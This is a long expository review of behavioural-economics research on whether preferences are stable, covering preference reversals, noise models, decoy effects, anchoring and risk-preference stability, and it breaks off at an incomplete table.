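In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic used pairs of bets like an 80 percent chance of winning $10 and a 20 percent chance of winning $40. Researchers call the first the P-bet, for its high probability, and the second the $-bet, for its large prize. Both pay nothing if lost and $8 on average. A participant might choose the P-bet but say it is worth $7 to her and the $-bet $10. An experimenter who traded with her at those prices could use her as a money pump, taking $3 from her in each round.

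Some participants make the opposite error, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic found very few of these reversals and many of the first kind. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found the same imbalance when 60 people chose between and priced five pairs of bets, such as a 70 percent chance of $12 and a 25 percent chance of $40. In 45 percent of cases people chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher, and in 2.7 percent they did the reverse. The difference, about 42 percentage points, is also the gap between the share of people who choose the P-bet and the share who price it higher. Many later tests compare only those two shares.

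A valuation task like this one works only if people have a reason to state their true values. To give them one, experimenters commonly use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names the lowest price at which she would sell the bet, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Her price affects whether she sells but not the amount offered, so exaggerating can only hurt her. If the bet is worth $8 to her and she asks for $11, she will miss the chance to sell it for $10.

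A price list measures how much a person values a bet by giving her a column of choices: the bet or $1, the bet or $2, and so on. The amount at which she switches to the money is her valuation. People answer these lists differently from single choices. In a 2019 experiment by Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 77 percent of people took $3 for sure over an 80 percent chance of $4 when they saw it as a single choice, compared with 55 percent when it was one row of a list.

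The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected reversals to disappear, or become much rarer, under stricter conditions. In 1979 they paid some participants according to their answers, in case people had been careless with imaginary money, and checked whether answers changed because people felt richer during the experiment. The reversals persisted. Critics then suspected that the random draws in the selling procedure caused the reversals, but they also occurred in experiments without such draws. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1990 study in which Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman paid people according to which bet they had priced higher, so that the exact prices did not matter. Tversky and his colleagues attributed most of the effect to people overpricing the $-bet, and only 5 to 10 percent of it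 to circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### One preference and two percentages

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that when choice and valuation tasks are not equally noisy, a reliable gap between choices and valuations does not necessarily mean that procedure invariance has failed. Most of these studies treated any such gap as a failure.

Suppose a person's indifference value for a lottery is 13, so that she likes the lottery exactly as much as 13 for sure. When she has to choose, she behaves as if the value were 13 plus an error with a standard deviation of 2. When she has to state a value, she is more precise, and her error has a standard deviation of 1. Now an experimenter offers her 14. She takes it unless her error in choosing exceeds 1, which is half a standard deviation, so she takes it 69 percent of the time. She states a value below 14 unless her error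 in valuing exceeds 1, which is now a full standard deviation, so her valuations favour the sure sum 84 percent of the time. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, other offers give different gaps:

| Sure offer | Takes it when choosing | States a lower value for the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31% | 16% |
| 13 | 50% | 50% |
| 14 | 69% | 84% |

Her preference is the same throughout, but the noisier task gives percentages closer to 50. At an offer of 12 she looks more cautious in her choices than in her valuations, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did, but at 14 the pattern reverses. The percentages agree only at 13, her indifference value, and an experimenter who doesn't know that value would offer it only by luck.

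But this kind of noise cannot push one percentage above 50 and the other below it if errors are symmetric, meaning that she is as likely to err upwards as downwards by any given amount. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, a single stable preference can produce any two percentages.

### How much disagreement noise allows

Experiments usually report percentages for a group, and people in a group can differ in their preferences and errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore work out which pairs of percentages a group with stable preferences could produce. Each experiment can be plotted as a point in a square, with the share choosing the safer option along one side and the share valuing it higher along the other.

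If errors are symmetric but people with different preferences may have different amounts of noise, the two shares can differ by up to 50 points, which covers three quarters of the square. If everyone has the same amount of noise whatever they prefer, the possible pairs of shares cover two thirds of the square. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, the group behaves like a single noisy person, so both shares must be on the same side of 50 percent, which still allows half of the square.

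O'Donoghue and colleagues compared these regions with two sets of data. The first contains 323 earlier experiments, nearly all on preference reversals and a few on price lists. The second contains 424 newer experiments by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who had collected choices and valuations from the same people for a different purpose. In 72 percent of the earlier experiments and 80 percent of the newer ones, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing. The traditional test, which assumes that stable preferences produce equal shares, rejects stable preferences in 67 percent of the earlier experiments and 55 percent of the newer ones. The table gives the results under the weaker assumptions. The figures in brackets are for experiments that fall outside the region by more than sampling error would explain.

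| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments outside | Newer experiments outside |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| The same, and noise unrelated to preferences | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| The same, and symmetric preferences | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

Even under the strictest assumptions, the results of 80 to 90 percent of the experiments cannot be distinguished from what stable preferences would produce. This undermines reading every gap as a reversal of preference, but it is much weaker evidence that preferences are stable, because the test is so easy to pass. With about 100 people per task, as in the earlier experiments, a share has to be above about 58 percent or below about 42 before a researcher can be confident which side of 50 it belongs on. The test rejects stability only if both shares fall outside that range, on opposite sides. Nearly half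 of the earlier experiments were outside the strictest region, but most of those were too small or too close to the border to count against stability.

### Following the same people

The newer data allow stricter tests because they link each person's choice to her own valuation and include several offers for each lottery. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groupings, each with one lottery, one valuation question, and four or six different offers.

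The first test used the average valuation in each grouping as an estimate of the average preference. If preferences are stable, most people should take the safer option when the offer is better than that average, and most should refuse it when the offer is worse. As predicted, the share choosing the safer option was 64.5 percent for offers above the average valuation and 36.4 percent for offers below it.

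A prediction about individuals was less accurate. Suppose the average valuation of a lottery is 10, and one person values it at 14. Her answer probably includes some upward error, so her true value is likely between 10 and 14, and she should take a sure 14 more than half the time. Likewise, someone who says 6 should take a sure 6 less than half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at the 3,280 cases in which the offer was within one row of the person's own valuation. When the offer was above average, 63 percent took the safer option, as predicted. When it was below average, 55 percent still took it, whereas the prediction was under 50 percent.

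In the most demanding test, they assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, and estimated the average indifference value separately for choices and for valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in 65 of the 84 groupings by one estimation method and in 69 by another, or roughly 80 percent.

These results come from the same data as the reassuring ones in the table, and the two are compatible. Suppose people's average indifference value is 12 when they choose and 13 when they state a value. Most people will then favour the sure sum if it is 14 and the lottery if the sure sum is 11, whether they choose or state a value. The majorities differ only if the offer falls between 12 and 13, so the simple test will usually miss the difference. A researcher who uses several offers for the same lottery can detect it by estimating the offer at which half of people take the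 sure sum, here 12, and comparing that with the average valuation of 13.

The differences between choosing and valuing had no uniform direction. People were more cautious when choosing in 54 percent of groupings by one method and 48 percent by the other. But the direction varied with the type of problem. When people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, they tended to be more cautious in choosing, by about $2 in expected value. When the lottery had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuing. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, people were not consistently more cautious in either task.

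In 80 percent of these experiments, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing, even though choosing apparently did not make them more cautious in general. Noise probably explains much of this, because extra noise in choosing makes people look cautious when the offer is below the average valuation, as with the offer of 12 in the example. The estimates suggest that choices varied about twice as much as valuations, and about 70 percent of the choices involved such offers.

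How far the second result counts against stable preferences depends on its assumptions. The calculation assumes that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, and that errors are unrelated to preferences and to each other. But the valuations were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the average. Suppose a third of people value a lottery at 6, a third at 13 and a third at 14, and they use these values in both tasks without any error. The average is 11, yet two thirds will turn down a sure 12. A researcher who assumed a bell curve would conclude that people valued the lottery more when choosing. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that any rejection may be due to the added assumptions. Lopsided valuations could account for some of the 65 or 69 rejections, but it is hard to say how many. It is less obvious why they would push the estimates one way for lotteries with two outcomes and the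 other way for lotteries with three.

### Reversals too large for symmetric noise

Another way to deal with noise is to ask each question several times. Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people at the University of Warwick consider an 80 percent chance of £12 (the P-bet) and a 25 percent chance of £50 (the $-bet). Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a series of sure sums, which let the researchers infer a value for the bet from how often they took it. They also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider. The slider always started at zero, and the instructions didn't mention buying or selling, because the researchers wanted the valuation task to feel as much like choosing as possible.

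When the researchers inferred values from choices, only 13 people had values that contradicted their usual choice between the bets. Twelve of them chose the P-bet although their inferred value for the $-bet was higher. So reversals were rare, though nearly all in one direction, and each person's choices were mostly consistent.

Direct valuations produced 118 reversals, 117 of them of the classic kind, even though Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of each person's four answers to reduce the effect of noise. The average value of the $-bet was £18.32 from the slider and £6.55 from choices. For the P-bet the averages were much closer, at £8.87 and £8.18. Eighty-five people, nearly half the sample, valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet can pay, yet chose the P-bet all eight times.

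These results fall outside even the largest of O'Donoghue and colleagues' regions. People chose the P-bet 80 percent of the time, but only 25 of the 184, or 14 percent, gave it the higher median value. The gap is 66 points, while stable preferences with symmetric noise can produce a gap of at most 50. The extra 16 points are too many to be sampling error in a group of this size.

How much more people valued the $-bet than the P-bet on the slider had essentially no correlation (0.005) with the same difference inferred from their choices. So even if choices are the "gold standard", as Freeman and colleagues regard them, the slider does not seem to measure the same preference with simply an inflated value for large prizes. If it did, the people who liked the $-bet most by one method should also like it most by the other. The slider answers were still far from random, since people who gave a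 high value to this $-bet also gave a high value to a similar one (a correlation of 0.92). People were consistent within each task but seem to have approached the two tasks differently, more or less as Slovic would expect. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which task reveals the true preference.

### Asking for a probability instead of a price

According to Slovic's scale compatibility hypothesis, people pricing a bet give too much weight to the prize because the prize and the price are both in dollars. Collins and James tested a version of this by changing the unit of the answer. In one task, participants stated the dollar price of a bet. In another, they started with a sum of cash and stated what chance of winning a given prize would make them willing to give up the cash.

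Collins and James also fitted a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have stable preferences but their choices and valuations are partly random. The table compares the model's predictions with what people did, as a percentage of all cases.

| Answer in | P-bet chosen, $-bet valued more | Model | $-bet chosen, P-bet valued more | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 45.0 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 20.3 |
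| Probabilities | 17.0 | 22.9 | 10.3 | 9.6 |

The combined rate of both kinds of reversal fell from 48 to 27 percent, and the model accounts for roughly the number that remained. It fails badly for dollar answers, because it predicts about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Collins and James conclude that classic reversals have two causes, the unit of the answer and random choice.

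That is plausible, but the second row is less informative than it looks. In the probability task, four pairs of bets could produce only the classic reversal, and the fifth could produce only the opposite one, so the proportions of 17 and 10 percent partly reflect the design. On the fifth pair, 52 percent of people made the opposite reversal. When answering in probabilities, people also more often gave answers that ranked a plainly worse bet above a better one. Collins and James point out that a valuation task can agree better with choices without being a better measure of what people want.

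A 2007 experiment by David Butler and Graham Loomes showed that changing the unit in which people value bets can make the opposite reversal more common than the classic one. When people stated values in money, 50 percent made the classic reversal and about 1 percent the opposite one. When they stated what chance of a larger prize would be as good as each bet, 5 percent made the classic reversal and 18 percent the opposite one.

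Scale compatibility can explain this, since an answer in probabilities should draw attention to the P-bet's high chance of winning. So can an older idea from Kenneth MacCrimmon and Smith, who suggested in 1986 that people have only a rough range of values for a bet. In the pair with prizes of $10 and $40, a sensible price is between $0 and $10 for the P-bet and between $0 and $40 for the $-bet, so someone who is unsure has more room to go too high on the $-bet. If she instead states an equivalent chance of winning $100, the limits are 80 percent for the P-bet and 20 percent for the $-bet, so she has more room to go too high on the P-bet. On this account, errors are not symmetric, so O'Donoghue and colleagues' limits would not apply, and a person could have a stable preference between the bets with only a vague idea of what either is worth. The account fits Loomes and Pogrebna's data less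 well. Someone who picks at random from a wide range should give quite different values for two similar $-bets, but their participants' values mostly kept the same place relative to other people's.

### The common ratio dispute

Economists have had a parallel argument about one of the best-known objections to expected utility theory. Under this theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. Suppose she prefers 16 francs for sure to an 80 percent chance of 21. If both probabilities are divided by four, she should still prefer the smaller prize, now a 25 percent chance of 16 francs against a 20 percent chance of 21, because dividing two values by four does not change which is larger. Many people instead choose the sure 16 francs in the first case but the 20 percent chance of 21 in the second. This is the common ratio effect,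 a form of the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

Noise can also produce this pattern. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in utility by four. Suppose the safer option's utility is higher by 1 in the first problem and by 0.25 in the second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The person will choose the safer option 84 percent of the time in the first problem and 60 percent in the second, even though she follows expected utility theory apart from her errors.

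For this reason, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should use valuations. They asked people what sure amount would be as good as the risky bet in the first problem, and what prize would make the safer bet as good as the riskier one in the second. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be equal. They found no systematic difference, though individuals varied widely, and concluded that there was no general common ratio effect.

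Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object to both halves of this argument. The imitation works only if noise affects each bet as a whole. If what varies is how much the person values 16 or 21 francs, her utility at any given moment ranks the options the same way in both problems, so the percentages should be equal. Valuations have their own bias, because a curved utility function converts noise in utility into noise in amounts of money, and this can shift the average amount by more in one problem than in the other. They prove that under reasonable assumptions expected utility theory is compatible with a wide range of valuations.

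They recommend asking only whether the majority changes sides. By this standard, 41 percent of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, both figures are 10 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think the difference arises largely because earlier researchers concentrated on the bets most likely to produce the effect.

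The majority rule, which also limits symmetric noise for a single person, is less safe for groups. Suppose 70 percent of people slightly prefer the safer option and choose it 80 percent of the time, while the rest strongly prefer the riskier one and always choose it. The safer option gets 56 percent of choices. After the probabilities are divided by four, noise lowers the first group's figure to about 58 percent, and the safer option gets only 41 percent of choices. Most choices now favor the riskier option, although nobody's preference has changed. Some of the 41 percent of studies could be cases like this.

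Repeated choices by the same person avoid that difficulty. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the earlier choice data were inconclusive. They had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took, so that they could apply the response-time test from their earlier work. The test identified a preference in about 89 percent of cases. Among students whose preferences it identified in both problems, 9 to 14 percent preferred the riskier bet when the alternative was certain, depending on the prizes. After the probabilities were scaled down, 52 to 65 percent preferred it.

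With only eleven repetitions, a student who slightly preferred the safer bet might choose the riskier one more often by chance. But this should happen to fewer than half of such students, and in two of the three sets of bets, more than 60 percent of all the students chose the riskier bet more often. Many of them probably did have preferences that violate expected utility theory.

Their results also bear on the argument about reversals. If noise were symmetric, the response-time test should always identify a preference. It failed in about 10 percent of cases here, and more often in earlier datasets. Small samples may explain some of these failures. If the rest come from asymmetric noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues' regions are too narrow, and a pair of percentages outside them does not prove that the preference changed. But the Zurich finding is itself compatible with stable preferences. A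 student who always prefers 16 francs for sure in the first problem and the chance of 21 in the second has a settled ranking of all four options, although expected utility theory cannot describe it.

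## Whether other options and arbitrary numbers change the preference

Noise can explain many of the differences between people's choices and the prices they give. It is much worse at explaining why, in some experiments, adding an option that almost nobody wants changes people's choices between the other options.

### A third beer

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a beer that cost $1.80 and was rated only 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer (the target), which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second (the competitor), which costs more. The attraction effect is people's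 tendency to choose the target more often when a decoy like this is added.

When the products were cars, the share of students choosing one of the two models was 44 percent without a decoy and 66 percent with one. These were small groups, but the target's share rose in 18 of 24 such comparisons, by 9 percentage points on average, and only about 2 percent of choices went to the decoy. Decoys that were worse than the target on the attribute where it was already weaker, like the beer rated 40, added 13 points to the target's share, and a beer rated 30 worked no better than one rated 40. A decoy with the target's quality rating and a price between those of the two beers added only 4 points.

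These results violate regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing one already there. If only 44 percent of students rank the target car above the competitor, no more than 44 percent can rank it above both the competitor and the decoy. So a random utility model can produce a 66 percent share for the target only if the errors or tastes it assumes change with the menu.

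The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and 78 percent of their choices were the same. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 69 went from the target to the competitor once the decoy was gone, and 40 went the other way. The target's overall share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers. But even if a decoy shifts a group's choices by 9 points, most of its members could have firm preferences that the decoy doesn't affect.

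Many later experiments test a weaker claim, that a decoy raises A's share among people who choose A or B. Suppose A and B each get 50 percent of choices. After the experimenter adds a decoy, A gets 48 percent, B 42 and the decoy 10, so A's share among people who choose A or B has risen from 50 to 53 percent. That contradicts the logit formula, in which the odds between two options never depend on a third. The result is still consistent with random utility in general, because A's share of all choices has fallen.

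The evidence that the attraction effect violates regularity is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that the effect reliably changed relative shares but only weakly raised the target's absolute share. An earlier meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

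### Numbers, pictures and shops

Few shoppers choose between products described by two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether the effect holds when people can see, taste or touch what they are choosing. It appeared in four of five cases where every attribute was a number, and in two of five where the numbers came with a picture or verbal description. It appeared in none of 27 cases where people could experience or see at least one attribute. In one of these, people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some were also offered a watery version of one flavor. Adding watery grape lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, though a drop of that size could be chance.

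Their cleanest comparisons use gambles. In the first experiment, people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516, and the decoy was a 23 percent chance of $507. The second experiment had smaller prizes. Some people saw the probabilities as numbers and others as shaded areas on a wheel. The table gives the percentage who chose the target, which was the riskier gamble.

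| Experiment and format | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First, numbers | 14 | 28 |
| First, wheel | 24 | 26 |
| Second, numbers | 21 | 37 |
| Second, wheel | 34 | 35 |

The decoy mattered only when the probabilities were shown as numbers. With the decoy present, numbers and a wheel gave almost the same results. Without the decoy, changing the numbers to a wheel raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble by 10 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other. These experiments show a limit to the attraction effect, but they are also evidence that the way a gamble is displayed can change what people choose.

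Defenders of the effect replied that many of the new experiments were bound to fail. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that a decoy will have no visible effect if people care much more about something else or don't notice that the decoy is worse than the target. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reports another objection, that a decoy shouldn't be repulsive. Frederick and colleagues had used a mouldy orange in one study and a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" in another. These objections are fair for the fruit and water studies but not for the gambles. Almost nobody chose the decoy gamble in either format, so people must have noticed that it was worse.

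A later study by Trendl and colleagues used films and was designed to meet the defenders' conditions. Rath reports in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy* that it found an effect of exactly zero, and suggests that the decoy films may not have actually been worse than the targets. That is hard to rule out, because viewers disagree about which films are worse.

The attraction effect does not depend entirely on numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had 2,293 people choose between products such as laptops and flats, described either by numbers or by bar graphs. The effect was robust overall, but its strength varied with the format and the order of the options. For walking shoes, people who chose one of the two main options chose the target 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected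 if there were no effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) offers a way to reconcile these results with failures to find the effect, by distinguishing visual attributes that people see as amounts, such as the length of a bar, from those they see as different in kind, such as the flavour of a drink. Numbers do not guarantee the effect either. Hayes, in *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, found that decoys described by numbers could drive people away from the target.

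Most of this evidence comes from imaginary purchases. Castillo notes that only one of 52 marketing experiments in an earlier review used real incentives. But imaginary purchases may not exaggerate the effect. In a 2017 experiment that Lang cites, the effect was larger when people had to pay for what they chose.

The largest study in real shops is *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, by Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025). They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain, using customers' online ratings to measure quality. They inferred which wines were available in each shop from what other customers bought there that day, and picked 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated. When one wine of a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the remaining wines, its share of the pair's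 sales rose by about 1 or 2 percentage points. The effect nearly disappeared among people who bought wine often.

The study did not randomly assign wines to shops, so some of this small difference could reflect differences between the shops' customers. It also measured relative shares, so it does not show a violation of regularity. Devine and colleagues mention a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect among recommended flights. Outside the laboratory, then, decoys seem to change few purchases, mainly those made by people with little experience of the product.

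### When the menu means something

A change in the menu can also give people a good reason to change their choice. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak. He orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. When the waiter mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, the man switches to steak. He detests both, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook. His choices violate regularity even though his tastes are stable.

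The economist Amartya Sen made a broader objection in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993). Choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. Taking X from one menu and Y from another is inconsistent only in relation to what the person is trying to do. One of Sen's examples is a guest who wants as much cake as possible but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice, so she takes the second largest. If the largest slice is not on offer, she will leave the one she chose before, because it is now the largest. She follows the same rule in both cases, as does Erna, who refuses the last apple.

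Huber and colleagues mention a woman in a small town who won't buy a hat if the shop has another like it, and a diner who never orders the most expensive dish, so that dish becomes acceptable once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. They argue that the attraction effect differs from these cases because it needs no special rule about the menu.

An analyst can again restore a fixed ordering by redescribing the options, for example as "steak from a good kitchen". We can rule out redescriptions that would fit any choices by checking that they make predictions that could fail. If the diner cares about the cook, a friend's recommendation should also persuade him to order steak, and frogs' legs on the menu should make no difference in a restaurant he already knows. If the guest wants to avoid looking greedy, she should take the largest slice when she eats alone.

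A description of the options has to do more than predict choices, though. "The beer that clearly beats another beer" predicts the attraction effect across many products, and an ordering that ranks this beer above the same beer on its own would fit the data and could be tested. But most buyers would probably deny that the poor beer gave them a reason to buy the other one, while the guest would defend her rule if someone pointed it out. A host who wants to please her has reason to treat the largest slice and the second-largest slice as different options. A shopkeeper has no such reason to treat the other beer as better whenever the poor one is on the shelf.

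The decoy might also give beer buyers useful information. A quality rating of 50 means little by itself, and seeing a beer rated 40 gives the buyer some idea of the scale. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may assume every product on offer is popular with someone. Neither idea works well for the gambles, where the chance and the prize are stated in full. A third gamble adds nothing to what people know about the first two, yet in one experiment it doubled the target's share. Information is a better explanation for the supermarket results, since inexperienced buyers have the most to learn from the shelf, though Devine and colleagues point out that frequent buyers may simply be choosing out of habit.

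A decoy can affect later choices from sets that don't include it. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes an experiment in which people first chose from a set with or without a decoy, and then from a new set with a middle option. People usually favour the middle option in such sets, but those who had picked the target when a decoy was present were less likely to do so than those who had picked the same option without one. They may have learned from the first choice which attribute they cared about, and then used it to make the second.

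### A social security number and a keyboard

If an accidental influence on one choice carries over to the next, a person could be consistent for years about a preference that began by chance. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made the best-known case for this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average. Each student wrote the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars. For each product, she said whether she would buy it at that price and then stated the most she would pay. Some answers could lead to real purchases.

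Students with higher numbers tended to offer more, even though the digits are effectively random and should not affect what a keyboard is worth to anyone. The table shows the average offers, in dollars, of the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | 9 | 26 |
| Cordless keyboard | 16 | 56 |
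| Ordinary wine | 9 | 28 |
| Rare wine | 12 | 38 |
| Design book | 13 | 30 |
| Chocolates | 10 | 21 |

Psychologists call a number that influences later answers an anchor. The anchors changed the amounts, but almost all students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. This pattern is called "coherent arbitrariness" because the level of the values is arbitrary, but they are orderly relative to one another.

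These are easy comparisons, since most people would agree that the rare wine is better. But the table also includes unlike goods, and students with the lowest numbers offered slightly more for the book than for the rare wine, while those with the highest offered clearly more for the wine. This difference may be chance, since each group had only about eleven students, but the experiment doesn't show that anchors have no effect on how people trade off books against wine.

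In another experiment, 132 students heard 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched sound. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. All the students then said how much they would want to be paid to hear it for different lengths of time. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds. They had just heard the sound, so they almost certainly knew what they were putting a price on. But they may have taken the researchers' figure as a hint about a normal price, which nobody could do with a social security number.

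Further experiments tested whether the effect of the first anchor wears off. When students met a different anchor with each new sound, the first one had the most influence. When groups of students competed to listen by bidding the lowest payment they would accept, bids within each group became more alike, but the gap between groups with high and low anchors did not close.

### Why a consistency test would miss the anchor

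Suppose an anchor multiplies everything a buyer would pay by a number k, which then stays fixed. She values a trackball at 8k dollars and a keyboard at 16k. If k is 1, she buys the keyboard at any price up to $16, and if k is 3, at any price up to $48. In both cases she is maximising

k × (8 × trackballs + 16 × keyboards) + money left over,

where she wants at most one of each product. If an economist recorded her purchases over many prices, they would satisfy GARP, the test for cycles in what purchases reveal, because one fixed utility function explains them all. She would also buy less when prices rose, as economic theory predicts. The record would contain no sign that a different number on the first day would have tripled her valuations.

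A test could detect the anchor's influence if the anchor changed partway through the record of her choices. If she turns down the keyboard at $20 and then, after a new, higher anchor, buys it at $50, her first choice implies that she prefers $20 to the keyboard, and her second that she prefers the keyboard to $50. Since she would also rather have $50 than $20, her preferences form a cycle. But the experiments with sounds suggest that the first anchor has the most influence. If so, people will usually stick to their first valuation, and the test will seldom show that it was arbitrary.

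Comparing what different people will pay doesn't reveal the effect of anchors unless a researcher has assigned the anchors. Otherwise, if one buyer will pay $16 and another will pay $56, an economist would ordinarily describe them as having different tastes.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak anchoring effects. When people valued lotteries instead, the anchors had no detectable effect.

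Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). The difference was in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant. They argued that a single surprising result deserves less confidence than its significance level suggests, not that anchoring is a myth. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one. They will get positive results for 80 true hypotheses and, at the usual 5 percent significance level, 45 false ones, so 64 percent of the positive results will be correct. If a second, equally strong independent experiment also supports a hypothesis, the chance that it is true rises to about 97 percent.

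Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined about fifty studies of what people would pay or accept, and found an average correlation of just under 0.3 between the anchor and the valuation. The correlations for Ariely and colleagues' six products ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. With 55 students, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.55, so the later average does not contradict the original result, but it suggests that the tripled price of the keyboard was unusual. Publication bias may have inflated the average.

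Researchers disagree about why the effect appears in some experiments and not others. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that the effect is robust and that differences in procedure do not explain the failures to find it. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people to value a bottle of wine after seeing a plainly random price, and found no effect. If that result holds, anchors in other experiments work partly because people treat them as hints about a reasonable price. Familiarity also seems to reduce the effect. In field experiments by Alevy, Landry and List (2015), anchors affected some consumers in unfamiliar situations, but there was no evidence that they affected experienced traders.

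The evidence still supports a moderate effect of anchors on how much people would pay for something, mostly when they have little else to go on. A correlation of 0.3 means that the anchor accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in valuations. The other 91 percent includes noise and differences in income, but much of it could reflect tastes that people had before they saw the anchor.

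## Whether preferences last over time

If people had tastes before they saw an anchor, they should still have most of them well after the experiment. Researchers check this by asking the same people the same questions again, or by following what people buy as prices change. If people choose differently, their preferences may have changed, or the difference may only be random variation in how they choose.

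### Noise and change in a repeated test

A test-retest correlation measures how well people's scores in one round predict their scores in the next. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the first round doesn't help. Suppose lasting differences between people produce 60 percent of the variance in scores on a questionnaire about risk, and noise, such as a passing mood or a misread question, produces the other 40 percent. If nobody's attitude changes, the correlation between two rounds will be 0.6. But it could also be 0.6 if the questionnaire had no noise and many people changed their minds.

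Retesting people after different intervals helps to separate the two. Noise lowers the correlation by the same amount after a week as after ten years, whereas the effect of change grows with time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, use a formula based on this difference:

correlation after t years = R × [1 − C × (1 − S^t)]

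R is the reliability, the share of the variance that isn't noise. C is the share of the reliable variance that can change, and S is how stable the changeable part is from one year to the next. If R is 0.6, C is 0.5 and S is 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.30.

People's preferences can change even when earlier and later measures of them are highly correlated. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, point out that people report less willingness to take risks as they age, but their order from most to least willing stays largely the same. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not change.

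### Attitudes to risk

Researchers measure attitudes to risk mainly by asking people how willing they are to take risks, asking how often they do risky things such as smoking, or giving them a task such as choosing between lotteries. Mata and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that measurements taken five years apart had a correlation of about 0.5 for self-reports but only about 0.2 for lottery choices, although the second figure is quite uncertain. Self-reports were almost as stable over ten years, and only slightly less stable than major personality traits.

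Bagaïni and colleagues analysed 358 measures of risk preference, using data from 579,114 people in 33 long-running surveys. The table gives their reliability estimates for each kind of measure, including the areas of life where it was most and least reliable.

| Kind of measure | Average | Highest | Lowest |
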